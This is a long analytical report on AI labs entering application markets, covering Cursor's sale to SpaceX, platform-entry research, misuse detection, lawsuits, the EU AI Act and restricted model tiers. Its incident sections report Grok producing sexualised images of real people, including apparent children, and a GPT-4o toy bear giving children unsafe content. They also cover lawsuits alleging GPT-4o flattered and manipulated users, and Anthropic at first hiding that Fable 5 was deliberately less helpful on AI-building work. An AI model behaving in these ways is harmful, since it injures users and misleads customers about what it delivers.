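Composer 2.5 cost a tenth as much per token as Opus 4.8 but about half as much as Luna, OpenAI's cheaper model. An application company that trains its own model to save money therefore competes with the labs' small models as well as their best ones. Models need different numbers of tokens for the same job, so the actual savings could be larger or smaller.

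Amplifying reports that Cursor says more than 85% of Composer 2.5 is its own work. That percentage is a poor measure of how independent Cursor had become, because everything it added depended on capabilities Kimi already had. Without an open model as good as Kimi, Cursor would have had to pay for all of the pretraining itself.

### From SpaceX's partner to SpaceX's product

Cursor needed more chips to train better Composer models, so in April 2026 it announced a training partnership with SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. SpaceX gained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for their joint work, according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026).

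Cursor could probably have stayed independent for a while. It was raising $2 billion at a valuation above $50 billion when SpaceX announced the option, Quartz (2026) reports. But $2 billion would not have bought access to what Cursor (2026) calls "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world", the chips used to train AI. SpaceX wanted Cursor's customers, who include many expert programmers. Its AI division also needed staff after losing dozens of engineers, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*.

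The two companies began working together before the purchase closed. Grok 4.5, released in July, was the first Grok model trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*), and it was available on every Cursor plan from the first day. Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August, two days before SpaceX completed the purchase.

On 14 August, the menu of models on Cursor's website listed both Grok and Composer, but by early November Cursor's *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software* listed only Grok. The menu doesn't show whether Composer survives inside Grok or has been abandoned. Cursor's agent harness has so far lasted better than Composer, the model built for it. At the end of November, SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build but kept the harness that had made it popular, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. AlternativeTo's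 *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that the harness now also runs SpaceX's separate command-line coding tool.

Ehsan (2026) points out in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that programmers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about whose model they used. They still have a choice in Grok Build, which offers models from Anthropic and Google, several open-weight models and, under the December agreement, OpenAI's entire GPT-6 family.

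But SpaceX now has a reason to steer them towards Grok. When Grok 4.6 appeared, SpaceX's AI division doubled the amount of use included in Cursor and Grok Build subscriptions for a week, according to tbreak. This was a mild promotion of a kind that any software company might run. Over time, though, SpaceX could use the default setting, the allowances and the order of the menu to favour its own model. The same kind of conflict of interest made Cursor's founders wary of Anthropic, but it is now on Cursor's own side.

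The purchase of Cursor also made its supply of outside models less secure for a time, because OpenAI tried to stop supplying its models over the new owner. Very few application companies could repeat what Cursor did. A ten-person company that makes software for dentists, for example, doesn't have Cursor's billions of dollars in revenue, its enormous supply of coding sessions to learn from, or a buyer with spare chips.

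### Records, regulation and close service

The dental company may do better by making its product hard to replace, through work that mostly doesn't depend on which model it buys. It could connect to the records system each practice already uses, learn which treatments each insurer will pay for, pass the required security reviews, and send someone to train the receptionist.

Healthcare has the clearest figures on how such companies are doing. In *2025: The State of AI in Healthcare*, Menlo Ventures estimated that American healthcare organisations would spend about $600 million that year on ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Microsoft's Nuance had 33% of that market, and the startups Abridge and Ambience had 30% and 13%. The labs whose models can write such notes were not among the leaders.

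Work like this is slow and expensive to sell. A hospital may take a year to approve a purchase, and each installation needs people who understand both the software and the ward. The company's revenue may therefore grow more slowly than a coding tool's, and it may need more staff for each dollar earned. It may also become vulnerable to another powerful company instead of an AI developer. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of a large share of American patients, announced its own scribe in August 2025, and a scribe that can't write into Epic's records is of little use to a hospital that uses them.

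Lawyers' need for reliable records and outside checks should protect legal startups in a similar way, although labs are trying to gain the same advantages. Specialising gives a company more time in fields where mistakes have serious consequences and the necessary data is held in someone else's system, but very little if its product mostly turns a prompt into text.

### When other platform owners entered

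Companies built on someone else's platform faced this problem long before language models. Researchers have measured what happened to these companies, known as complementors, when the platform's owner began selling a competing product, and the results are mixed.

In *Competing with Complementors*, Zhu and Liu (2018) followed 163,853 products that outside merchants sold on Amazon in 22 categories. Within ten months, Amazon had begun selling 3% of them itself. It tended to pick popular, well-reviewed products and avoid those that required a lot of effort from the seller. Shipping became cheaper for customers and demand for the products rose, but the affected merchants, especially small ones, became less likely to expand on Amazon.

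Android app developers also pulled back when Google threatened to enter their markets. *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) compared threatened apps with others before and after the threat increased. Developers updated the threatened apps less often and raised their prices. Once Google entered, they cut updates and raised prices further. They also shifted effort to new apps and to apps that Google didn't threaten. Wen and Zhu think this shift may have reduced waste, because many of the apps offered similar features.

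Google's release of Google Photos in 2015 had the opposite effect. Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2018), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, compared photography apps with similar apps in other categories, 6,620 in all. They estimate that Google's entry made a major update to a photography app 9.6% more likely. The best explanation they found was that Google Photos got more people interested in photography apps, and other developers improved theirs to attract some of them. The effect was stronger for larger developers with a wider range of products.

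These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies cover different kinds of products and measure different outcomes. A merchant who sells the same kettle as Amazon can't improve it, but the maker of a photo editor can add features that Google left out. Foerderer and colleagues counted updates, and a developer can release more updates while earning less. Wen and Zhu measured what happened to the threatened apps and found that developers moved some of their effort elsewhere.

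The attention effect probably holds for AI coding. Cursor's annualised revenue doubled to more than $2 billion in the three months to early 2026, while use of Claude Code was growing rapidly. Claude Code may have made many companies willing to pay for coding agents, and some of those companies may then have bought Cursor. Moving effort to another product is harder for AI startups than it was for Android developers, because most AI startups have only one product. For example, a legal startup that gives up contract review has to rebuild its business around something else.

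AI application companies also pay their competitor each time someone uses their product, which Android developers generally did not. If a lab keeps its API price high and its subscriptions cheap, a rival that loses money on every new customer won't survive on attention alone. This disadvantage is partly offset because an application company can replace its model without making its users switch products. An Android developer who wanted to leave Google had to rebuild the app for the iPhone and find new users there.

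Intel, as a platform owner, tried to reassure the outside companies whose products complemented its processors. *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets* (Gawer and Henderson, 2007) draws on interviews inside Intel about how it decided which markets to enter. The study is qualitative and reports no effect size. Intel knew it could not make everything that would persuade people to buy computers with its processors, and that outside companies would hold back if they expected Intel to squeeze their profits later. It separated the groups that encouraged outside companies from those meant to profit in the same markets, and gave away some of its technology.

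Like Intel, AI labs cannot build every useful application themselves, but they have weaker incentives to show restraint. Intel earned most of its profit from processors, so it gained more from a thriving market for other companies' products than it would have from owning such a market. A lab that expects model prices to fall wants the profit from applications for itself. Anthropic's public statement that it may compete in "select categories" also falls short of a structure that would make restraint believable.

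### A fall in share prices is not a lost customer

Shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters fell when Anthropic released its legal plugins, before either company had lost its customers. A small change in investors' forecasts can cause a large fall.

Suppose a company will earn $100 million next year, investors require a 9% return, and they expect profits to grow by 5% a year for ever. The usual formula divides next year's profit by the required return minus growth, which values the company at $2.5 billion. If investors cut their growth forecast to 4.5% because of a lab's announcement, the value drops by 11%, to about $2.2 billion, even though every customer is still paying. The investors may be right, but this will only become clear from later renewals.

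In coding, companies switched en masse to Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026, often at the expense of GitHub Copilot and Cursor, according to Bratton in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models*. Data from Ramp, which issues corporate cards, showed a slight decline in the share of AI-buying businesses that used Cursor, even as their spending on it continued to grow. Cursor was losing share but still getting much bigger because the market was expanding so fast. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Menlo Ventures put business spending on AI coding at $4 billion in 2025, up from $550 million a year earlier.

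Investors in Cursor behaved differently from those in RELX. They valued the company at $2.5 billion at the start of 2025, shortly before Claude Code appeared, and at $29.3 billion that November, according to Quartz. SpaceX then paid twice that for the company, though in its own shares. These prices also reflect expectations, and are no better as evidence that customers would stay.

### Has labs' entry reduced independent development?

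AI labs' entry into coding has not stopped outsiders from building tools, but the largest products are no longer independent. The three tools that together held more than 70% of the market in early 2026 now belong to Anthropic, Microsoft and SpaceX. Cursor's sale made its investors rich, so a count of failed startups would miss its loss of independence. Cognition, Lovable and Zed remain independent, as do many smaller developers.

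The equal split between the three tools may also be out of date. Anthropic's annualised revenue across all its products rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures collected by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. If Claude Code grew at a similar rate, it is probably now well ahead of Cursor.

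Startups outside coding were doing well when labs began to enter their markets. Menlo, a large investor in Anthropic, found that AI startups took 63% of business spending on AI applications in 2025, up from 36% in 2024. Menlo compared startups with established software companies, so its figures don't show how startups fare against labs. In law, Anthropic released its plugins and Claude for Legal in 2026, and a law firm that signed a two-year contract in 2025 hasn't yet had to decide whether to renew.

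The largest gap in the evidence is whether startups survive after a lab enters their field. A useful study would list the companies in a field before a lab entered, and record for at least two years which ones closed, changed business, were sold or kept growing. It would do the same in a similar field that labs had left alone, much as Foerderer and colleagues compared photography apps with others. For example, it could compare contract review with software for building permits. The study would also need renewal rates and the number of new companies founded, since the founders a lab discourages most never start a company. Labs could help by reporting how much of their revenue comes from their own applications and how much from companies that compete with those applications.

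## Who can detect and prevent harm

When a lab builds both the model and the product, one company holds the user's account and conversations and can change how the product responds. When another company builds the application, the two companies split this information and the ability to act on it. How much this matters depends on where the warning signs appear. Most signs of a mental health crisis are in the conversation, while most signs of fraud are outside it.

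### A teenager in crisis

Suppose a sixteen-year-old who uses ChatGPT for homework starts writing at night about feeling worthless. OpenAI has weeks of earlier chats and the age the user gave at sign-up, and it also predicts users' ages. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, users it predicts are teenagers get extra protection against harmful topics and encouragement to seek real-world support. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out how the model should treat users aged 13 to 17.

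The model can refuse to discuss methods of self-harm and suggest a crisis line. OpenAI can also alert a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's, or have staff look at the conversation. All of this works less well if the age prediction is wrong.

Now suppose the teenager uses a study app that another company built on OpenAI's API. The app's maker runs the login, so it may know the student's school year, and it stores past conversations. OpenAI receives only what the app sends. Unless the app's instructions mention that the user is sixteen, the model can only estimate the user's age from the text.

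OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* leaves much of the work of protecting minors to the app's maker, which must take reasonable steps to keep content suitable for them. The suggested steps include content filters, monitoring with a way to escalate dangerous conversations, and age checks where appropriate. Before handling personal data from children under 13, the maker must arrange for OpenAI to retain none of it. This protects the children's privacy but prevents OpenAI from reviewing several weeks of conversations for a worsening pattern.

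If a student is at risk while using an app built on OpenAI's model, the app's maker can call a parent or a teacher. OpenAI doesn't know who the student is, so it can help only through the model's reply. It could block the student, but that would just end the conversation.

### A fraud campaign

Suppose a fraudster wants 5,000 emails, each telling a named office manager that an invoice is overdue. If the fraudster writes them in ChatGPT, OpenAI can see the account, the payment card details and how fast the requests arrive, and it can close the account. But the emails look like ordinary business emails, because the fraud is in the bank details or the linked page, which the fraudster can add later.

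The developer of a marketing application built on OpenAI's API has the recipient list, the links and any complaints that come back, and can hold a customer's first mailing until someone checks the links. OpenAI sees thousands of polite emails, which are normal for a marketing company, so it has little reason to suspect abuse.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but doesn't require that application companies attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that stands for one user without naming them. If OpenAI suspects a user, it can delay the answer while it runs more checks, or block the identifier. OpenAI warns that if its systems detect suspicious cybersecurity activity from a company that sends no identifiers, the whole company may temporarily lose access to the models involved.

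These tools have gaps. OpenAI says it currently blocks individual codes for suspicious biology and chemistry. It doesn't mention fraud as a reason for blocking a code, although its general rules forbid fraud. It also can't reverse a block, so a mistake is permanent for that code. A blocked fraudster may be able to open another account with the same application, and the application's maker is responsible for preventing this.

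The fraudster may also buy API access directly, with no honest company in between. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government ID, because "a small minority of developers" were deliberately breaking its rules. Dataconomy (2025) reports that each ID can verify one organisation every 90 days.

| | OpenAI, in ChatGPT | Maker of an outside application | OpenAI, behind that application |
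|---|---|---|---|
| User's age | Stated age and a prediction | Whatever it asks for or a school supplies | Only what the request reveals |
| Earlier conversations | Those on the account | Those it stores | What the maker sends, subject to retention limits |
| Purpose | What the user writes | Also recipients, links and complaints | A guess from the text |
| Refusing | Yes | Yes, before or after the model answers | Yes |
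| Warning someone else | Parents with linked accounts, or the police | Parents, teachers or the police | Difficult without the user's name |
| Limiting or banning | One account | One account | One identifier, or the whole company |

### Keeping the model on the lab's servers

OpenAI can refuse requests whether it builds the application or another company does, because the model runs on computers OpenAI controls. In 2020, researchers often published their models for anyone to download, so OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead. Sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were too large for most companies to run. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by adjusting access, which it could not do once people had their own copies.

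*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turns this practice into a general theory. It argues that a developer should let people use a model without giving them enough information to rebuild or alter it. Controls on use can be part of the model or part of the procedure around it. To prevent medical diagnosis, for example, a developer could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want to diagnose patients. Controls on copying and modification protect the controls on use, because someone who has the model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

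Publishing only part of a model works badly. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would give offensive replies, so they released it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Some users couldn't run it at all, while others found substitute code online and could run the complete chatbot.

Shevlane's safety argument included applications built by outside developers. An application can have a narrow purpose, such as answering mathematics questions. Its developer can put a few examples before each question, showing the model answering mathematical questions and declining a political one. The lab can monitor incoming requests and notice if the application becomes a general chatbot.

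Critics may object that this gives developers too much power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and adds that releasing a model lets each person use it freely but gives nobody a say in how others use it. The objection is stronger when the lab also sells applications, as Anthropic does, because the power it has to cut off a harmful application is the one it used against Windsurf.

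The argument for hosted access weighs against releasing model weights, but it doesn't settle whether AI developers should build end-user products. A lab that sells only an API and a lab that sells only its own chatbot both host their models.

### The end of application review

OpenAI originally checked each application before it could go live. Reviewers asked who the end users were, how risky and open-ended the application was, and how the developer would deal with misuse. They were wary of applications that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject.

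OpenAI loosened this system in steps. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list for API access but still reviewed applications before launch, according to the company. On 25 October 2022 it let developers launch without waiting for approval. Its registration form from this period required developers to send end-user identifiers, which are now optional. On 9 November 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring registration, according to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2026).

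OpenAI's stated reason for dropping registration, which a developer copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, was that automated and manual monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less "up-front friction". OpenAI's experience gives some support to the claim about misuse, because reviewing a developer's plans before launch can't show what users will do. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3. The company had prepared for political disinformation but also found spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. It had capped the length of outputs to discourage propaganda, but a pilot study showed that the caps had little effect on violations.

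The reason was also commercial. Tens of thousands of developers were using the API by late 2021, and reviewing each product would have slowed sales. Three weeks after ending registration, OpenAI released ChatGPT, the kind of open-ended chatbot it had discouraged outside developers from building.

OpenAI has partly restored prior approval. Since 20 November 2026, companies have needed its approval to resell direct access to its models, but not to use a model for their own applications' features. OpenAI therefore no longer routinely asks a new toy company who its end users are.

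### What a model cannot know

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think developers put too much faith in making models themselves safe. Their main example is phishing. A model can't tell a phishing email from a marketing email if it never receives the linked page, so the only way it could refuse all phishing is by refusing to write emails. They would put most defences where attackers use the text, with tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious links.

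They accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful in any context and that a model should refuse to make it. They also see a possible advantage in hosted models, because a lab can review an account's past requests, and hundreds of messages reveal more than one. When people use a model through an outside application, though, OpenAI can group messages by user only if the application's maker sends identifiers.

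Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safeguards do belong in the model. He argues that choosing the right place for each one takes skill and that blanket rules don't help. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, draw a similar distinction between work on a model's general dangers, such as help with making bombs, and the traditional safety engineering practice of judging a system in the setting where people use it. An engineer assessing a self-driving car, for example, considers the road layout, speed limits and weather.

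Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and make weaker claims about accidents. Their argument applies better to the fraud case than to the teenager's, because a fraudster can hide the criminal part of the plan from the model, while a person in crisis often types the warning signs into the chat. Training the model to respond well therefore helps more in a crisis than against fraud, and it protects people in every application that uses the model. The application's developer can still supply the user's age and history, and provide someone to call.

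### Who pays to make a model safer?

Even a company in a good position to prevent harm may not profit from doing so. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells a language model to several competing companies. Accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, cost these companies money through fines or lost reputation, but the provider bears none of these costs directly.

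The provider first collects *n* examples for safety training, which benefit every customer. It then negotiates a fee with each company. Each company can collect *k* further examples for its own version of the model, and finally they compete for customers. A company's accident cost for each unit it sells is:

*b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

Here *b* sets the size of the cost, and *β* sets how quickly training reduces it. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples suit a travel agency less well than the agency's own. If each of its own examples costs *λ*, and *A* is the profit the company gains when its cost per unit falls by 1, it collects examples until:

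*k* + *n*^*ρ* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

Competition makes *A* larger than the value of the same saving to the industry. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take business from other agencies. The agency counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry they are mostly a transfer. But competition also shrinks each agency's profits, so *A* falls as more competitors enter, and agencies have less reason to invest in safety.

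When four companies sell fairly similar products (*γ* = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation, where 0 means unrelated and 1 identical) and *β* is 1, each company values a cost reduction at twice its worth to the industry. If 100 units of safety training would maximise industry profit, each company chooses about 141. Market welfare, which also counts customers' gains from the products, is highest at 150. A company can therefore invest more than is best for its industry but still too little for its customers. Tsoy's main welfare measure also leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers.

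The provider has the opposite problem. Suppose an example costs a company 10 and the provider 1, *n* examples from the provider are worth √*n* of a company's own (*ρ* = 0.5), and each company splits the gains from its deal equally with the provider. With 100 examples from the provider, each company gets the equivalent of 10 of its own. Another 300 would cost the provider 300 and raise the equivalent to 20. Each company could then collect 10 fewer examples, saving the four companies 400 in total. But the provider would recover only half of that, 200, through higher fees, so it stops at 100. If it charges by the token, as labs do, it stops at about 77.

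The companies make up the difference, so each still reaches 141. In this example, the provider's restraint makes the same level of safety more expensive. Requiring the provider to collect 400 examples would save the industry money. In practice, a two-person startup may not be able to collect its own safety data, which the equations don't account for.

Tsoy doesn't include a lab with its own product, but his results suggest what integration might do. A company that owned the model and all four applications would keep the full saving of 400, so it would collect the provider's 400 examples. Without competitors, it would aim for 100 rather than 141, assuming it sold the same amount as before. Integration could therefore improve the model's basic training but weaken the pressure to make each product safer. This is an inference from the industry-profit calculation, not a result Tsoy proves. A lab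 that owned one application and supplied three rivals would have mixed incentives, because its safety training would lower its rivals' costs too.

Moving liability from the companies to the provider changes little in Tsoy's economic model, because the provider raises its fees by the same amount. New liability encourages safety training, but it also lowers profits, which can discourage that training. Tsoy covers ordinary failures that more training data can reduce but leaves out catastrophic risks, and he assumes that the AI model doesn't give any company enough of an advantage to drive out its competitors.

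### Failures in labs' own products

OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT and is also the company people sue over the product. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations with ChatGPT were but never ended them, Fortune (2025) reports.

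OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had told Raine to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Months of conversation could contain both that advice and the harmful replies his parents describe. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI did enough, but neither side's account suggests that it lacked information.

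In December 2025, the family of a woman killed in a murder-suicide in Connecticut sued OpenAI and Microsoft, in the first case to link a chatbot to a homicide (Fortune, 2025). On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases be coordinated (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general announced lawsuits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

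Another group of cases concerns a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that people present at the shooting filed thirty complaints in federal court on 2 September. OpenAI had banned the shooter's first ChatGPT account months before the attack, but the plaintiffs allege that the shooter continued the same conversations on a second account. According to Edelson PC (2026), a law firm suing the company, OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't alert the police, and Sam Altman has apologised publicly. OpenAI had noticed the danger, but banning the account did not warn the people at risk.

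Grok's failure was even easier to detect. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of X's sister company xAI, to undress people in photographs. It often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

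xAI controlled the model, the product and the network on which the pictures spread, and users stated their purpose openly in their requests. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and five days later it announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing. Regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations that month. Because xAI owned every stage, it could change the product within days once it chose to, but that control hadn't prevented the abuse.

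### Failures in outside applications

In November 2025 the consumer group US PIRG tested Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In longer conversations the bear explained how to light matches and discussed sexual practices. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules. FoloToy withdrew its toys, reviewed their safety and put the bear back on sale later that month. Futurism reported that the bear's settings then offered newer OpenAI models.

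FoloToy knew it was selling its bear to children and had the most reason to test long conversations. OpenAI could disable the bear everywhere at once, but acted only after outsiders published their findings. OpenAI's old review questions about end users and open-endedness would have raised obvious concerns about the bear.

A spam operation called AkiraBot is closer to the fraud example. In April 2025, the security company SentinelOne reported that AkiraBot's operators had used OpenAI's API to write a different message for each website they targeted, which helped the messages get past spam filters. They had reached at least 80,000 sites. OpenAI disabled the account's API key after SentinelOne shared its research. The operators were OpenAI's direct customers, so there was no application company that could have noticed the mailing list.

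### Why counting cases doesn't settle it

ChatGPT has far more users than almost any outside application, so the far larger number of lawsuits about it doesn't show that it is less safe. If one user in ten million came to serious harm each year in either arrangement, a chatbot with 800 million users would have 80 cases a year, while a thousand applications with 50,000 users each would have five in total.

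Cases involving outside applications are also harder to find. A family can see the name ChatGPT on a phone, but may never learn which lab's model ran a companion app or a toy. Law firms look for more clients with similar claims against a well-known defendant, and Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states share the same counsel and filed complaints with long identical passages. Most of the claims against OpenAI remain allegations that it disputes.

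The labs could supply some of the missing numbers. In 2022, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. No comparable figure exists for applications that use its API, and OpenAI may not be able to produce one without user identifiers.

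Researchers could also run the same scripted conversations through ChatGPT and other applications that use the same model. The scripts would need to include a user whose condition worsens over several weeks, because short tests would have missed much of what the bear did. These tests would compare safeguards directly, but they couldn't show how often real users are harmed.

### Does product revenue hurry releases?

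Several plaintiffs blame commercial pressure for the harm. Jay Edelson, the Raine family's lawyer, said the trial would examine whether OpenAI rushed out a dangerous version of ChatGPT "to try to win the AI race". Fortune (2025) reports that seven lawsuits in November 2025 alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and flattered users. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch was stressful for its staff.

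GPT-4o went into the API as well as ChatGPT, so we can't conclude from its launch that products were the cause. A lab that sells only an API also loses money by waiting, because application companies can switch to a rival's newer model. A consumer chatbot probably adds to the pressure to release quickly, because people form habits around the first good one they use and a late lab may not get them back.

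Anthropic's history shows that a lab can lose ground by delaying a release. The company trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic explained that it had chosen to use the model for safety research before releasing it to the public, partly to avoid speeding up the race. By the time it released Claude in March 2023, ChatGPT had the lead. Anthropic had no large customer base in 2022, so its decision shows that a lab can wait before it depends on sales, but it is weaker evidence that a lab can wait once it has computing bills to pay every month.

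Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid commercial pressure by selling nothing. It has raised billions of dollars on the promise of a single, distant product. But its co-founder Ilya Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview that the plan might change, partly because the work could take a long time and partly because there is value in people seeing powerful AI in use. A company without users learns little about misuse it failed to predict, such as the medical spam that surprised OpenAI in 2022.

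Revenue can pay for safety work, as OpenAI argued in 2020, but only if the lab spends it that way. Customers sometimes prefer the safer model. OpenAI developed its InstructGPT models mainly as alignment research. They follow instructions better than the original GPT-3, and developers overwhelmingly preferred them. OpenAI acknowledged that safety and profit can also conflict, since a more powerful model may take longer to test and so delay profits. A company that benefits from long conversations can also have a reason to prefer a model that flatters users.

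### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models and companies that build systems on them. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also tell the companies that build on a model what it can and can't do. Providers of the most powerful models must test for and reduce large-scale risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

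Under the EU's AI Act, an application's maker has duties that depend on what the product does. The maker must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It may not exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way that causes serious harm. Much stricter rules cover "high-risk" uses. A study app that grades students would normally count as high-risk, but one that only explains algebra would not. Most of these stricter rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

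For the teenager in crisis, this puts much of the responsibility on the company that runs the product, which is also the company most likely to know the user's age. The Act does less about the fraudster. Criminal law covers a single phishing campaign, which would concern the model's provider under the Act mainly if the model made such crimes possible on a much larger scale.

A lab that sells only finished products built on its own model still has to follow the model rules. The Act treats the model as being on the market once the lab puts it into its own application, so the lab has both sets of duties. An application company can also take on a model provider's duties if it changes a model enough. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing used to train the original. A company that only writes instructions for Claude would be far below that, but one that trains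 an open-weight model as heavily as Cursor did might have to check whether it exceeds the threshold.

An application's supervisor can also depend on who developed its model. The European Commission's AI Office can supervise an application when the same company developed both the application and its model. National authorities generally supervise applications built on another company's model, and can ask the AI Office for help if they can't get the information they need about that model. Anthropic's legal tool could therefore come under the AI Office and Harvey's under a national authority, even if both ran on the same version of Claude.

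## When labs keep their strongest models from outside developers

A lab that runs its model on its own computers can choose who uses the model. It can restrict access to keep a dangerous ability away from criminals, or to save its best model for its own products. A developer who can't get access may not know the lab's reason.

### Five levels of access

Labs can keep a model for their own staff, share it with selected partners, approve customers one at a time, sell everyone a version with some abilities reduced, or sell everyone the full model. Anthropic's recent models include an example of each.

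| Access | Who can use the model | Example | What Anthropic's own products get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Anthropic's staff | Mythos 5 before outside testing began | Staff can use it to build products |
| Selected partners | Organisations Anthropic chooses | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No general release to Claude users |
| Case-by-case approval | Applicants who pass Anthropic's checks | Mythos 5.2 | Claude Security, a code scanner, runs on it |
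| General release with limits | Everyone, but some requests fail or go to a weaker model | Fable 5.2 | Similar limits, with an automatic switch to the weaker model |
| Full release | Everyone, with only long-standing safeguards | Opus 4.6 | The same model |

"Full" is relative, because Anthropic blocks some requests about biological weapons on all its recent leading models.

A lab's products can benefit from a model that no customer can use yet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes how staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release. In one example, a product engineer used it to add an option to two Claude Code tools. The job was small, but Cursor's engineers couldn't yet use Mythos 5 for similar work.

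Other labs also have restricted tiers. In April 2026 Besanson listed Google's Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's research previews alongside Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic offered it only to organisations that build or defend important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also got access. They paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, after using up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic.

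By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

The restriction also affected developers with no interest in hacking. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its most capable model yet for coding, but companies that made coding tools could not use it because it was also better at hacking. Ordinary Claude Code customers did not have access either.

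### Fable 5 and its hidden limits

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the next version as Fable 5, for everyone, and Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners. Both had the same weights, but Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was told. Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

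Anthropic at first hid from customers that it had limited Fable 5's help with building leading AI models, including the software that prepares training text, systems for training across many computers, and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less usefully. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

According to an excerpt quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic argued in the original system card that its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, and that limits in the model would stop companies willing to break them. In the revised card, Anthropic adds that it worries about speeding up developers whose models may be just as dangerous but have weaker safeguards.

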